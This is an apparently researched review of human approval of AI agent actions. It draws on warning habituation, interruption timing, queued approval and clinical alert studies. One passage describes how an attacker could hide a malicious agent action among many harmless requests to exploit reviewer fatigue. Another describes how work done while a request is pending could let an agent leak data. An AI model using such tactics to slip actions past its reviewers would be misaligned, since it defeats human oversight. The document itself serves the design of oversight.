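With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake and real publishers almost equally often, so most were evidently not using the name to decide. The five-second wait raised refusals of the fake by 30 percentage points and refusals of the real one by only about four. That is better discrimination, since a design that merely annoyed people would have raised both by similar amounts. (Refusing the real publisher wasn't always a mistake, because some people may not have wanted the software.)

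Bright colours worked nearly as well as forced attention the first time people saw a warning, but hardly worked after repetition. A designer who tests approval prompts only on people seeing them for the first time could easily choose one that stops working with repetition.

The improvement in telling dangerous requests from harmless ones did not clearly carry over to another decision. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 573 people to let a game access either a harmless cookie or every file on their computer. Having to type out the permission raised refusals of the dangerous request from 49% to 93%, but also of the harmless one from 43% to 77%. With the five-second wait, people refused 73% of the dangerous requests and 64% of the harmless ones. These groups had only about 30 to 40 people each, so the figures are rough, but much of the effect seems to have come from making people more likely to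 refuse either request.

Making people pay attention also takes time. The mouse movement took people a median of 37 seconds at first and under five once they had learned it, which still added three or four seconds to each dialog. For a reviewer with 500 requests a day, four extra seconds per request would add 33 minutes. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, varied how often people saw the dialog before the text changed. More repetition cut the share who noticed at once to about a third, though repetition had less effect on designs that required some action. Typing stayed slow even with practice, so the researchers preferred the mouse movement.

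These repetition experiments lasted only minutes, and participants lost nothing by missing the message. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) added a financial penalty in *Replication*, an online study of 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus each time they correctly clicked through a harmless warning, but lost everything they had accumulated if they clicked through a real one. They made fewer wrong choices with money at stake, and larger bonuses had a larger effect. A first loss also made people more careful, at least for a short time. Repetition still had an effect even when participants had money to lose.

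Browser designers have tried the less demanding approach of making the safe choice look like the recommended one. After Google redesigned Chrome's connection warning this way in version 37, the share of people who turned back in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%. That increase includes people who turned back from harmless sites, so it doesn't show that anyone became better at recognising danger. In Claude Code's prompt for `npm test`, by contrast, three of the four answers approve the command.

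### Attention as a budget

*Oversight Has a Capacity* applies these ideas to agents with a simulation. It treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request draws on, whether the action is harmful or not. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly at the ℓth request is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before attention begins to fail. If C is 25, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th request, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and catches only one in five from the 65th onwards.

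The paper applies this curve to 125 actions that its author labelled by hand, 83 of them as needing either approval or a block. A guard, a program that scores each action for risk, selects which ones the reviewer sees. If the guard sends every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% if it sends only the riskiest 64%. Filtering lets some dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer is more alert for the rest.

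An attacker could exploit the same curve by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If there were 50 harmless actions, a guard that sends 88% of them to the simulated reviewer would produce 44 requests, and the malicious action would then get past the reviewer 40% of the time. A guard that sends 26% would produce 13, leaving the reviewer fully alert.

These results come from a curve the author chose, not from observations of human reviewers. The conclusion that more review can be less safe follows from that curve, as the author acknowledges. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. The curve depends only on the number of requests, so it can't distinguish habituation from fatigue, and it doesn't include recovery after a break.

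The mix of actions is also unusual, since two-thirds of them were dangerous. In ordinary work, harmless requests would use up nearly the whole budget, so a guard that could reliably remove them might help even more than in the simulation. But this guard could avoid missing any dangerous action only by sending practically every safe one to the reviewer as well.

### Why agent prompts are harder than browser warnings

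Agent prompts appear far more often than the warnings people heed. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about five weeks. The developer at Nuro whose approvals Anthropic described used to get a hundred prompts a day. The students in the phone experiment saw only about five warnings a day, but the rejection rate still fell by 32 percentage points among those who always saw the same design.

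Agent prompts are also nearly all false alarms, if prompts for harmless actions count as false alarms. People who obey malware warnings are almost always right to do so, but a developer who reads every agent prompt mostly learns that reading it was unnecessary. Changing the prompt's colour may slow habituation, but it won't make more of the prompts worth reading.

Browser warnings are also easier to understand. A malware warning states that the site is dangerous, while an agent prompt usually shows a command and leaves the developer to work out whether it is safe. Forcing people to pay attention to "Miicr0s0ft" worked because the misspelling was visible in the text, but typing out `npm test` would reveal nothing about the script it runs. Making the developer type a folder's name before a command deletes it could help, but the harness would first have to identify which part of the command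 matters.

Finally, refusing an agent is more inconvenient than heeding a security warning. People who turn back from a malicious site usually give up only one page, and in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' repetition experiment, participants who pressed "No" could finish early with full pay. Refusing a command in Claude Code creates more work for the developer. Developers who notice a problem therefore have more reason to ignore it than the participants did.

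An agent prompt would be more like a malware warning if it appeared only when a classifier had found a specific danger, and if the prompt named that danger. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the planted commands and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in a thousand were harmful and those rates held, about 18% of such prompts would concern a real danger. That share is still far below the accuracy of malware warnings, but it is about 180 times what it would be if every action produced a prompt.

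## Prompts that wait for a pause in the work

Even a prompt about a real danger can come at a bad time, such as when a developer is halfway through tracking down a bug. The developer then has to judge the agent's action while trying to remember where they were. Some researchers have tried holding messages until people reach a pause, and others have made messages easier to ignore. These changes can work against each other, because good timing tends to increase the attention a message gets, while a quieter design tends to reduce it.

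### Four ways to interrupt

McFarlane (1999) distinguished four ways for a computer to interrupt someone. An immediate interruption requires a response at once. In a negotiated interruption, the computer signals that it has a message and the person decides when to deal with it. In a mediated one, a program chooses the moment. Scheduled interruptions come at times fixed in advance.

These methods differ in how soon a person answers (timeliness) and how good the answer is likely to be (accuracy). The table applies them to approval requests. Its last two columns are inferences from how each method works, not measurements.

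| Method | Example with an agent | Timeliness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A prompt that takes over the screen | The fastest answer | At risk, since the person is still thinking about something else |
| Negotiated | A list of requests the developer can open at any time | Up to the developer, who may never open it | Better if the developer picks a quiet moment |
| Mediated | A prompt held until the developer stops typing | Depends on how soon the program detects a pause | Depends on whether the pause is real, since people also stop typing to think |
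| Scheduled | A review session every hour | Half an hour's wait on average, an hour at most | Better if the developer has set the time aside, but requests arrive in a batch |

McFarlane (1998), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, compared the methods in an experiment where 36 people handled interruptions while doing another task on a computer. The results supported the main hypothesis about how to coordinate interruptions but gave only mixed support to the more specific predictions. McFarlane took this as a sign of trade-offs among the methods. A company choosing a method for its agents would therefore have to decide whether a late answer or a wrong one does more damage. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, adds that people may be able to manage several activities at once if they have the right kinds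 of control over them.

### Warnings in the middle of a task

Most research on interruptions measures how much a message harms the work it interrupts. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examines how an interruption affects people's response to the message itself, which matters more for approval.

In the first experiment, 24 people lay in a brain scanner and judged permission warnings like those Chrome shows when someone installs an extension. They had to reject any warning that contained a malicious permission and accept the rest. Beforehand, they took a quiz on the list of permissions until they got every answer right.

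Each person judged 18 warnings in each of three conditions. In one, they memorised a seven-digit code, judged a warning while keeping the code in mind, and then picked the code out of a list. In another, they picked out the code before seeing the warning. In the third, they saw only warnings.

People responded wrongly to 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted the memory task, 8.8% of those that came after it and 7.4% of those shown without the task. The last two figures did not differ significantly. People had about seven seconds to respond in all three cases, so a shorter deadline can't explain the extra mistakes.

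These percentages match 99, 38 and 32 errors in 432 warnings, the total under each arrangement, so they appear to combine malicious requests that people accepted with harmless ones they rejected. People judged more accurately after the task, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting more of the malicious requests.

People may have made more mistakes when a warning interrupted the memory task because they had trouble recalling which permissions were malicious. In the scans, the medial temporal lobe, a brain region that helps people recall facts, was less active during these interruptions than when people saw only warnings. The people whose activity fell most also tended to make the most extra mistakes, and the fall accounted for about 27% of the variation between them. This is a correlation among only 24 people, though, and the code was chosen to occupy their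 memory. A developer fixing a bug has other things in mind, but also has to remember what the agent is supposed to be doing and what the project's rules forbid.

For the second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers to identify good and bad moments to show a real Chrome message that offered to remove unwanted software. They recruited 856 people online to watch a 30-second video, describe it on another website and copy a code to receive their pay. The message appeared at one of nine moments, chosen at random for each person, and stayed on the page until they answered it or closed the page.

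| When the message appeared | People who did not respond |
|---|---|
| While a page loaded | 22% |
| While the website processed the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page opened | 45% |
| On moving to the second website | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing the description | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the payment code | 87% |

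All five pauses did better than any of the four moments in the middle of something. But people were about twice as likely to ignore the message between tasks as when they had nothing to do except wait. This complicates the case against blocking prompts, because a developer who is watching the agent work may have nothing else to do when it stops to ask, and so may give the prompt their full attention. The same prompt interrupts a developer who has moved to another program.

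The second experiment measured only whether people responded, and clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response. Jenkins and colleagues counted dismissals because some people in a pilot test had suspected that the message itself was malicious and dismissed it, which is a thoughtful response. People who answered during a pause also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers read as a sign of thought. But neither measure shows that people made better decisions when they answered during a pause.

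*Press accept to update now*, an exploratory study of fake software updates, comes closer to measuring how often people miss dangers. People were more likely to accept fraudulent update messages that interrupted a demanding memory task than ones that appeared afterwards, though this also depended on what the message said. The result suggests that waiting for a pause could help people catch more dangers as well as respond to more prompts.

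### Quieter notification requests in Chrome

Holding a prompt until a pause still means asking the person to respond. Google went further by making websites' requests to send notifications less intrusive, as *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) describes. These requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome in March 2020, and people refused or ignored most of them.

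Chrome's old prompts already allowed a rough comparison of blocking and non-blocking designs. On Android phones, people had to choose "Allow" or "Block" before they could continue browsing. On desktop computers, they could leave the prompt open and carry on. The average Android user granted 23% of requests, refused 54% and ignored 3%. The average desktop user granted 12%, refused 15% and ignored 36%. (In the remaining cases, people closed the prompt without choosing.)

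If the blocking design caused the difference, it increased denials and nearly doubled grants. Bilogrevic and colleagues believe the design had a significant influence but could not separate its effect from that of other differences between phones and desktops. They also suspected that some Android users picked an answer they didn't want just to reach the page.

The new design replaced the blocking Android prompt with a small bar showing that notifications were blocked. On desktops, an animated bell with a line through it appeared in the address bar. People could keep browsing unless they wanted notifications, in which case they had to click the quiet prompt and allow them.

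In a trial with users of Chrome's test version, the Android bar reduced the grant rate by 89% compared with the old prompt, and the desktop bell by 79%. Many people who would have said yes evidently didn't notice the quiet request or didn't bother to act on it. Google therefore used the quiet design only for people who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days and for websites whose requests people refused unusually often.

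A second experiment, with more than 40 million users, compared this selective system with the old prompts.

| Average per user | Android, old | Android, selective | Desktop, old | Desktop, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 20.1% | 19.1% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Refused | 56.1% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Ignored | 4% | 20% | 39.6% | 44.4% |

On Android, refusals fell by about 18 percentage points while ignored requests rose by 16, so many people who would have clicked "Block" probably kept browsing instead. This spared them an interruption and did little harm, but only because ignoring a request had the same immediate effect as refusing it, which was that the website got no permission. If a developer ignores an agent's request to run a necessary command, the work stalls, or the command runs without review if the timeout default allows it.

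The experiment doesn't show that people made better decisions either, because Bilogrevic and colleagues counted grants and refusals without knowing which websites would go on to send spam. The system also changed the design, removed the block on Android and selected who saw the quiet version, so the results can't show what each change contributed.

Google later replaced the rule about three refusals with a model that predicts, partly from a person's recent answers, whether they are very unlikely to grant a request. The prediction determines how prominently the prompt appears, which makes this a form of mediated interruption. Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Interrupt Me*, surveyed 13,100 desktop users about the quieted prompts. Of those who responded, 84% found the quieting at least moderately helpful and 51% hadn't noticed the prompt.

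The notification prompts were designed to be easy to miss, but that would be a fault in an agent's request to delete a database. A model trained on Claude Code users' answers would also make the opposite prediction from Chrome's. These users approve 97% of requests, so the model would usually predict approval, and a harness that acted on that prediction would run the command instead of blocking it.

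### Suggestions after a commit

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of unprompted AI suggestions during real programming work. For five days, professional developers used a feature of the JetBrains code editor Fleet that offered to improve their code. They could open each suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

The feature made 229 offers. Of these, 155 came just after a commit, when a developer saves finished work to the project's history, and developers opened 52% of them. Another 39 came after a developer declined an AI edit. Developers opened 31% of these and dismissed 62%. The other 35 came after requests that the AI classified as too vague, and developers opened 46% of those.

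Kuo and colleagues conclude that developers are more receptive at natural boundaries in their work. That is plausible, but the situations they compared differed in more than timing. Someone who has just declined an AI edit has a reason to doubt the AI's next idea, and one participant said such offers felt "like advertisement". The data also came from only 18 machines, 8 of which were still active on the fifth day, so a few keen users could have strongly affected the percentages.

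Opening a suggestion is also different from judging it correctly. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 10 of which are harmful. A developer who opens and accepts them all has an engagement rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, while one who opens only the 10 harmful ones and rejects 9 has an engagement rate of 10% and a catch rate of 90%. Kuo and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, so accepting more of them would not necessarily have been an improvement.

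Decision times are just as hard to interpret. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. The assistant's own suggestions were more often ready-made changes that took one click to apply, which may explain some of the difference, though Kuo and colleagues interpret it as a gain in efficiency.

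In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) compared public documentation for five deployed coding agents and found no clear evidence that any of them considers how disruptive an interruption would be before asking. They propose that an agent should interrupt only when the expected benefit outweighs the harm of breaking the developer's concentration, and that it should treat staying silent as a choice in its own right.

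A prompt that interrupts someone's work may set them back by much more than the time it takes to read. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption when they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on architecture or security.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer loses 12 minutes of concentration when a prompt arrives in the middle of a task but only 2 minutes when it arrives at a pause. Waiting for the pause then saves 10 minutes. If the agent is idle during the wait, and the developer values its time as much as their own, a delay of up to 10 minutes is worthwhile. If the agent can do other work for three-quarters of the delay, that limit rises to 40 minutes. Queued approval therefore makes it more practical to wait for a pause than a blocking prompt does, because the agent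 can keep working.

### How an agent continues while a request waits

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes queued approval in a working system for managing maintenance jobs and other business tasks. Of the agent's 85 tools, 20 require approval. The system also raises an action's risk level in some cases, such as when the action affects more than 10 records, and asks for approval if the level is high enough.

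1. The harness records the exact action. Pan and Hou's system saves the tool's name, its arguments, the records it refers to and the assessment of its risk.
2. It holds the action and anything that depends on it. The agent receives a reference number instead of a result.
3. The agent continues with independent work, or tells the user that a request is pending.
4. The harness collects the reviewer's decision and passes it to the agent. If the reviewer refuses, Pan and Hou's system includes the reason.
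5. The harness checks whether the conditions behind the approval still hold.
6. It runs the recorded action or drops it, and releases or cancels the steps that depended on it.

The record made in the first step prevents the agent from changing the command after the reviewer has read it. The fifth step guards against changes to whatever the command will affect.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes a way to do this check. The system ties each decision to a standard form of the action, the version of the rules in force and a digital fingerprint of the system's state. In Fatmi's example, the system first holds an email for human approval, then refuses the same email if the state changes. In tests, the system blocked all 50,000 attempts to run an action under outdated rules.

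Choosing what to include in the fingerprint is difficult. If it covered every file in a project, the agent would invalidate its own request by editing any other file, but a fingerprint that covered too little could miss a relevant change. The harness therefore has to determine which conditions matter for each action, which may be hard for a command that runs a long script.

### A database change at ten o'clock

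Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers choose a preferred language. The agent has written the code and now needs approval to add a field to the live customer database, with four steps remaining.

| Step | Time | Does it depend on the database change? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the field to the live database | 5 minutes | This is the action held for approval |
| Write tests that use a sample database | 15 minutes | No |
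| Write a help page about the new setting | 10 minutes | The agent can write it now, but it is useless if the developer refuses |
| Release the code that uses the new field | 10 minutes | Yes, it would fail without the field |

The agent sends its request at 10:00. The developer is fixing a bug and answers at 10:40. With a blocking prompt, the agent waits 40 minutes, then spends another 40 on the four steps and finishes at 11:20.

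With queued approval, the agent writes the tests and the help page by 10:25. It then waits, because the release depends on the database change. When the developer approves at 10:40, the harness checks that the command is the same and that nobody has altered the structure of the customer table. The agent adds the field, releases the code and finishes at 10:55.

The queue saves 25 minutes, the time the agent spent on the tests and the help page. In general, the time saved is the shorter of the wait and the independent work. If every remaining step had depended on the database change, the agent would have waited as long as with a blocking prompt.

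A queue also lets the developer finish fixing the bug before reading the request. This should help them judge the request more accurately, if the results from the brain-scanning experiment carry over. Even with a queue, they wouldn't get this benefit if the harness showed the request at 10:00 and they answered it straight away.

### What waiting costs

If a colleague restructures the customer table at 10:20, the developer's approval at 10:40 may apply to a table that has since changed. The harness should drop the action and send a new request, so the developer has to review the change twice. This will happen more often the longer requests wait. An agent may also repeat a request while the first is still pending. Pan and Hou give each action that changes data a key, so that if the agent repeats the action within 24 hours, the system returns the earlier result instead of running it again.

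Queues can also grow without limit. An agent that stops at every prompt has at most one request open, so the blocking prompt limits the reviewer's backlog as well as the agent's progress. Suppose a queued agent makes 6 requests an hour for eight hours, or 48 a day, and the developer answers 15 at each of three daily pauses. Three requests remain after the first day and 15 after a five-day week. With a second agent, 51 remain after one day. Errico's cap on the number of held actions would partly restore the limit that blocking prompts impose.

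If the developer refuses the database change, the 10 minutes the agent spent on the help page are wasted. At Claude Code's refusal rate of 3%, the expected waste is only 0.3 minutes, so letting the agent write the page is well worth it on average. But if an agent has spent a whole morning on work that assumes approval, the reviewer knows that refusing will waste that work, which could push them towards approval just as an idle agent does. It is therefore safer for the harness to limit how much the agent builds on an unapproved action.

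Work that looks independent may also make the held action more dangerous. Errico points out that reading a confidential file and sending an email can each be permitted, yet together they can leak data. Suppose an agent asks to connect to an outside server and, while it waits, reads customer records for another task. The connection could now carry data that the agent didn't have when it asked. To catch this, the harness would have to consider what the agent has read since making the request, as well as the command and the files it touches.

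### Better timing without a test of judgment

Neither queued system has been tested for how well people review the held requests. Pan and Hou's agent completed 88% of 50 tasks with their tools and 64% with conventional ones, but that experiment compared two whole sets of tools and didn't examine how well reviewers decided. Fatmi measured the software's speed and its resistance to attempts to bypass it.

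The timing studies don't fill this gap. Chrome's records and the JetBrains study show how people responded, but include no known harmful requests. The brain-scanning experiment had right answers, but its participants judged short, self-contained warnings within seconds of finishing a task. A developer who opens a request 40 minutes after the agent made it may have forgotten, or never known, what the agent was trying to do. Working this out takes effort, and a developer who skips it could judge the request less accurately than someone who had been watching the agent.

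## Drug alerts and mammograms in hospitals

In hospitals, researchers can often find out whether a reviewer was right. A biopsy shows whether a radiologist's suspicion was correct, and a patient's chart shows whether a blocked drug was needed. Hospitals also differ in how they review. Some drug alerts block a doctor's order, while others only appear at the side of the screen. Some radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) while the woman waits, and others read them later in a batch.

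### An alert that doctors couldn't click away

The blood thinner warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a stronger measure, a pop-up window that blocked the order. It displayed instructions to stop the other drug or, if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, to call the pharmacy. Clinicians could also override the block by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but did so for only seven alerts. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop.

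The trial assigned 1,971 clinicians to either the alert or the usual phone calls. A response counted as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 57% of the 194 alerts. In the control group, they did so on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The alert worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective, though the two groups still differed at the end.

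However, four patients in the alert group did not get the treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four patients' records showed an infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

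The four patients were among only 52 in that group whose orders triggered the alert, so about one in 13 missed or waited for a drug they needed. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed this harm. To find out, someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs and see how many were harmed. The 57% figure includes orders that clinicians gave up but should have kept.

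The roles are also reversed compared with agent approval, because here software checked a person's decision, so the 57% doesn't estimate how many bad actions a human reviewer would catch. The delays are more relevant because the alert blocked the drug by default, and a patient went without it unless the clinician took a further step. An agent's request that is refused when it times out creates the same risk if nobody notices that the work wasn't done.

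### The same alert for the same patient

Most drug alerts are easier to dismiss. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening, plus about 1,000 drug alerts. The clinicians accepted around a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

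Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for this. Clinicians might be overloaded with complicated work and uninformative alerts, or they might respond less to an alert the longer they had been seeing it, which is close to habituation. The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

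If extra reminders caused the 30% drop in acceptance, adding a fourth reminder to a visit that already had three would reduce the total number accepted, because four reminders at 70% of the old acceptance rate yield only as many acceptances as 2.8 reminders did before. These clinicians received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit, so some may already have passed that point. But the study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time for each reminder.

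The evidence against habituation is weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But all six were added to a system that was already showing clinicians thousands of other messages. If people can become used to the general look of a security warning, clinicians may have been habituated to a new reminder before they first saw it.

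About a third of drug alerts are repeats. Clinicians who overrode the first alert about a patient, by going ahead with the order, overrode 99.9% of the later ones. This may be careless, or it may be sensible if the clinician has already decided that the patient can safely take both drugs. Ancker and colleagues did not check which overrides were appropriate. A high override rate also doesn't prove that clinicians learned nothing from the alerts. In the interviews reported in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians described helpful alerts as "good to know" even though these often didn't change the treatment.

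### Passive alerts that people miss

An obvious response to alert fatigue is to stop interrupting people and leave the information where they can find it. *Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce CArdiovascular REcommendations for Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, 2025), a randomised trial at more than 60 cardiology practices, compared two ways of recommending a life-saving heart failure drug that doctors often fail to prescribe. Some cardiologists saw an alert at the top of the patient's chart during the visit. Others received a message between visits listing several patients who might need the drug, and a third group received neither. The trial covered 2,211 patients and excluded those with known reasons not to take the drug. The table shows how many patients received a new prescription for it.

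| Cardiologists | Neither tool | Message between visits | Alert during the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7% | 15.6% | 29.6% |
| Busiest third | 5.5% | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| Others | 14.8% | 19.6% | 28.2% |

The message resembled a review queue in that cardiologists could read it when they had time, and it stayed in the inbox until they deleted it. But it produced one extra prescription for about every 26 patients, while the alert produced one for about every six. One cardiologist who tried an early version ignored it because the list of patients was too long.

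Without the alert, the busiest cardiologists prescribed the drug least often, but they responded to the alert at least as well as the others. This agrees with Ancker and colleagues' finding that workload did not affect alert acceptance. A busy person may forget to look for a problem but still respond when it is pointed out at the right time.

The alert had other advantages, though. It appeared while the cardiologist was seeing the patient and offered an order already filled in. But the message could concern a patient who wasn't due back for weeks, and one tester asked for it to include the date of the next visit. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference came from visibility, timing or convenience.

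*Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) offers more direct evidence that people miss passive alerts. The researchers watched 12 clinicians use two versions of a heart failure alert, one that popped up when the clinician placed an order and one that appeared as a link in a sidebar. Seven of the 12 didn't quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. One clinician said of the link, "I never would have noticed it in the first place." Four of the seven had recently seen the same advice in the pop-up version.

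Many of the clinicians still liked the passive version because it didn't hold up their work. Some already went through the sidebar checklist at the end of the day, and for them it worked as a delayed review. Others said they would put off a passive alert and then forget it. One doctor admitted to dismissing pop-ups almost unread when there were many of them. Several clinicians suggested keeping the alert in the sidebar and having it pop up only if nobody had dealt with it by a certain time.

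Blecker and colleagues noted that earlier comparisons hadn't consistently favoured interruptive alerts. More recent comparisons mostly have. European Medical Journal's *Interruptive Alerts Boost Suicide Risk Screening* reports a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which pop-ups led to more suicide risk assessments than passive alerts did. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* likewise found clinicians much more responsive to interruptive alerts about helping patients stop smoking. Postponing these alerts saved clinicians no time over completing them, partly because postponed alerts came back.

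Clinicians can respond to an alert without judging it carefully. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that the share of sinusitis patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after an interruptive alert was switched on. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert, which is long enough to follow its advice but leaves little time to notice if the advice is wrong.

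Much of the wider research on drug alerts also has weak methods. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 randomised trials, only two of which hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants. Of its 56 before-and-after studies, only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. But none of the comparisons described here suggests that clinicians ignored passive alerts because they had read and rejected the advice, and in Blecker and colleagues' study, most hadn't seen the alert.

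### Mammograms read now or later

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Recalling a woman who does not have cancer is like refusing an AI agent's harmless action, and finding a cancer is like catching a harmful one. The radiologist can read the images while the woman waits or in a batch after she has gone home, but must record a verdict either way.

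*Comparison of recall and cancer detection rates for immediate versus batch interpretation* (Ghate, Soo and colleagues, 2005) is a retrospective study of 7,373 women whose mammograms were read either immediately or in batches. Radiologists recalled 18% of women when they read the images immediately and 14% when they read them in batches. They found cancer in about 0.5% and 0.4% of women, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The table uses more precise cancer figures (0.49% and 0.43%) from *Immediate mammo read offers little more than instant gratification*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

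| Per 1,000 women | Read while she waited | Read later in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for further tests | 180 | 140 |
| Cancers found | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Sent for tests but had no cancer found | 175 | 136 |

Batch reading spared about 39 women in every 1,000 from unnecessary tests. The number of cancers found hardly differed between the groups, but it was only about 17 in each. By a rough calculation, batch reading could have found anywhere from nearly four fewer cancers per 1,000 women to two or three more, so the study can't rule out a serious loss in detection.

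Ghate and colleagues also didn't assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists had earlier mammograms for comparison 79% of the time in the batch group and 83% in the other group. Earlier images usually help a radiologist dismiss harmless features, so this difference probably didn't cause the batch group's lower recall rate, but other differences between the groups might have.

Ghate and colleagues suspect that pressure, distraction and having the patient nearby led radiologists to order more images instead of making a decision. If so, the radiologists did whatever was easiest at that moment, as a developer may do by approving an action when an agent is waiting. With the patient in the next room, ordering another image was easiest, so immediate review pushed radiologists towards caution.

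Lower recall in batches could therefore reflect either better concentration or the greater inconvenience of calling a woman back. Data from another clinic make it easier to separate these explanations, because the women there weren't waiting for an answer in either of the two periods compared. Radiologists first read 7,984 mammograms between phone calls, procedures and other patients, and later read 1,538 in uninterrupted batches. The recall rate fell from 20.1% to 16.2%. They found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 7.2 after it, but the second figure is based on only about 11 cancers. The lower recall rate suggests that uninterrupted reading helps even when nobody is waiting, though other things may have changed between the two periods.

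Larger studies have found smaller differences. *Batch Reading and Interrupted Interpretation of Digital Screening Mammograms* (2021) compared batch and interrupted reading across about 90,000 examinations, some of which included tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The recall rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower in batches, both with and without tomosynthesis. Cancer detection rates were almost the same. With tomosynthesis, radiologists detected 5.37 cancers per 1,000 examinations in batches and 5.41 with interruptions, compared with 4.27 and 4.44 without tomosynthesis.

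Differences between radiologists could explain some of these results, but one study followed the same 17 radiologists through both arrangements. AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates* reports that their recall rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8% when their hospital in Boston switched to reading mammograms in batches during the pandemic. The fall was concentrated among radiologists who had recalled more than 10% of women, whose average fell from 12.7% to 9.7%. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next. Cancers found per 1,000 women fell from 7.2 to 6.3, which could easily be chance.

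Some comparisons don't favour batches. *Impact of Immediate Interpretation of Screening Tomosynthesis Mammography on Performance Metrics* found no significant difference in recall or cancer detection, though only 1,212 of its 5,518 mammograms came from batches. AuntMinnie's *Double reading, online interpretation boost breast screening results* describes a 2003 Michigan study in which suspicious findings were more likely to be correct with same-day than next-day reading. On balance, the evidence suggests batches modestly reduce false alarms. Any effect on cancer detection is too small for these studies to measure reliably.

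### One million women and the end of the batch

Reading forty mammograms in a row could also make a radiologist less attentive. In laboratory experiments, people who watch for rare targets often detect fewer of them over time, a decline psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a remedy in England, where two people read every woman's mammograms.

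If two readers check a batch of mammograms in the same order, both may be tired by the end. If one of them starts from the end instead, at least one should be fresh for each woman. In a trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, software randomly assigned 37,688 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1.19 million women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres.

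Changing the order made practically no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women and recalled 4.14% when the orders were opposite, compared with 0.87% and 4.17% when the order was the same. The trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.4 cancers found per 1,000 women.

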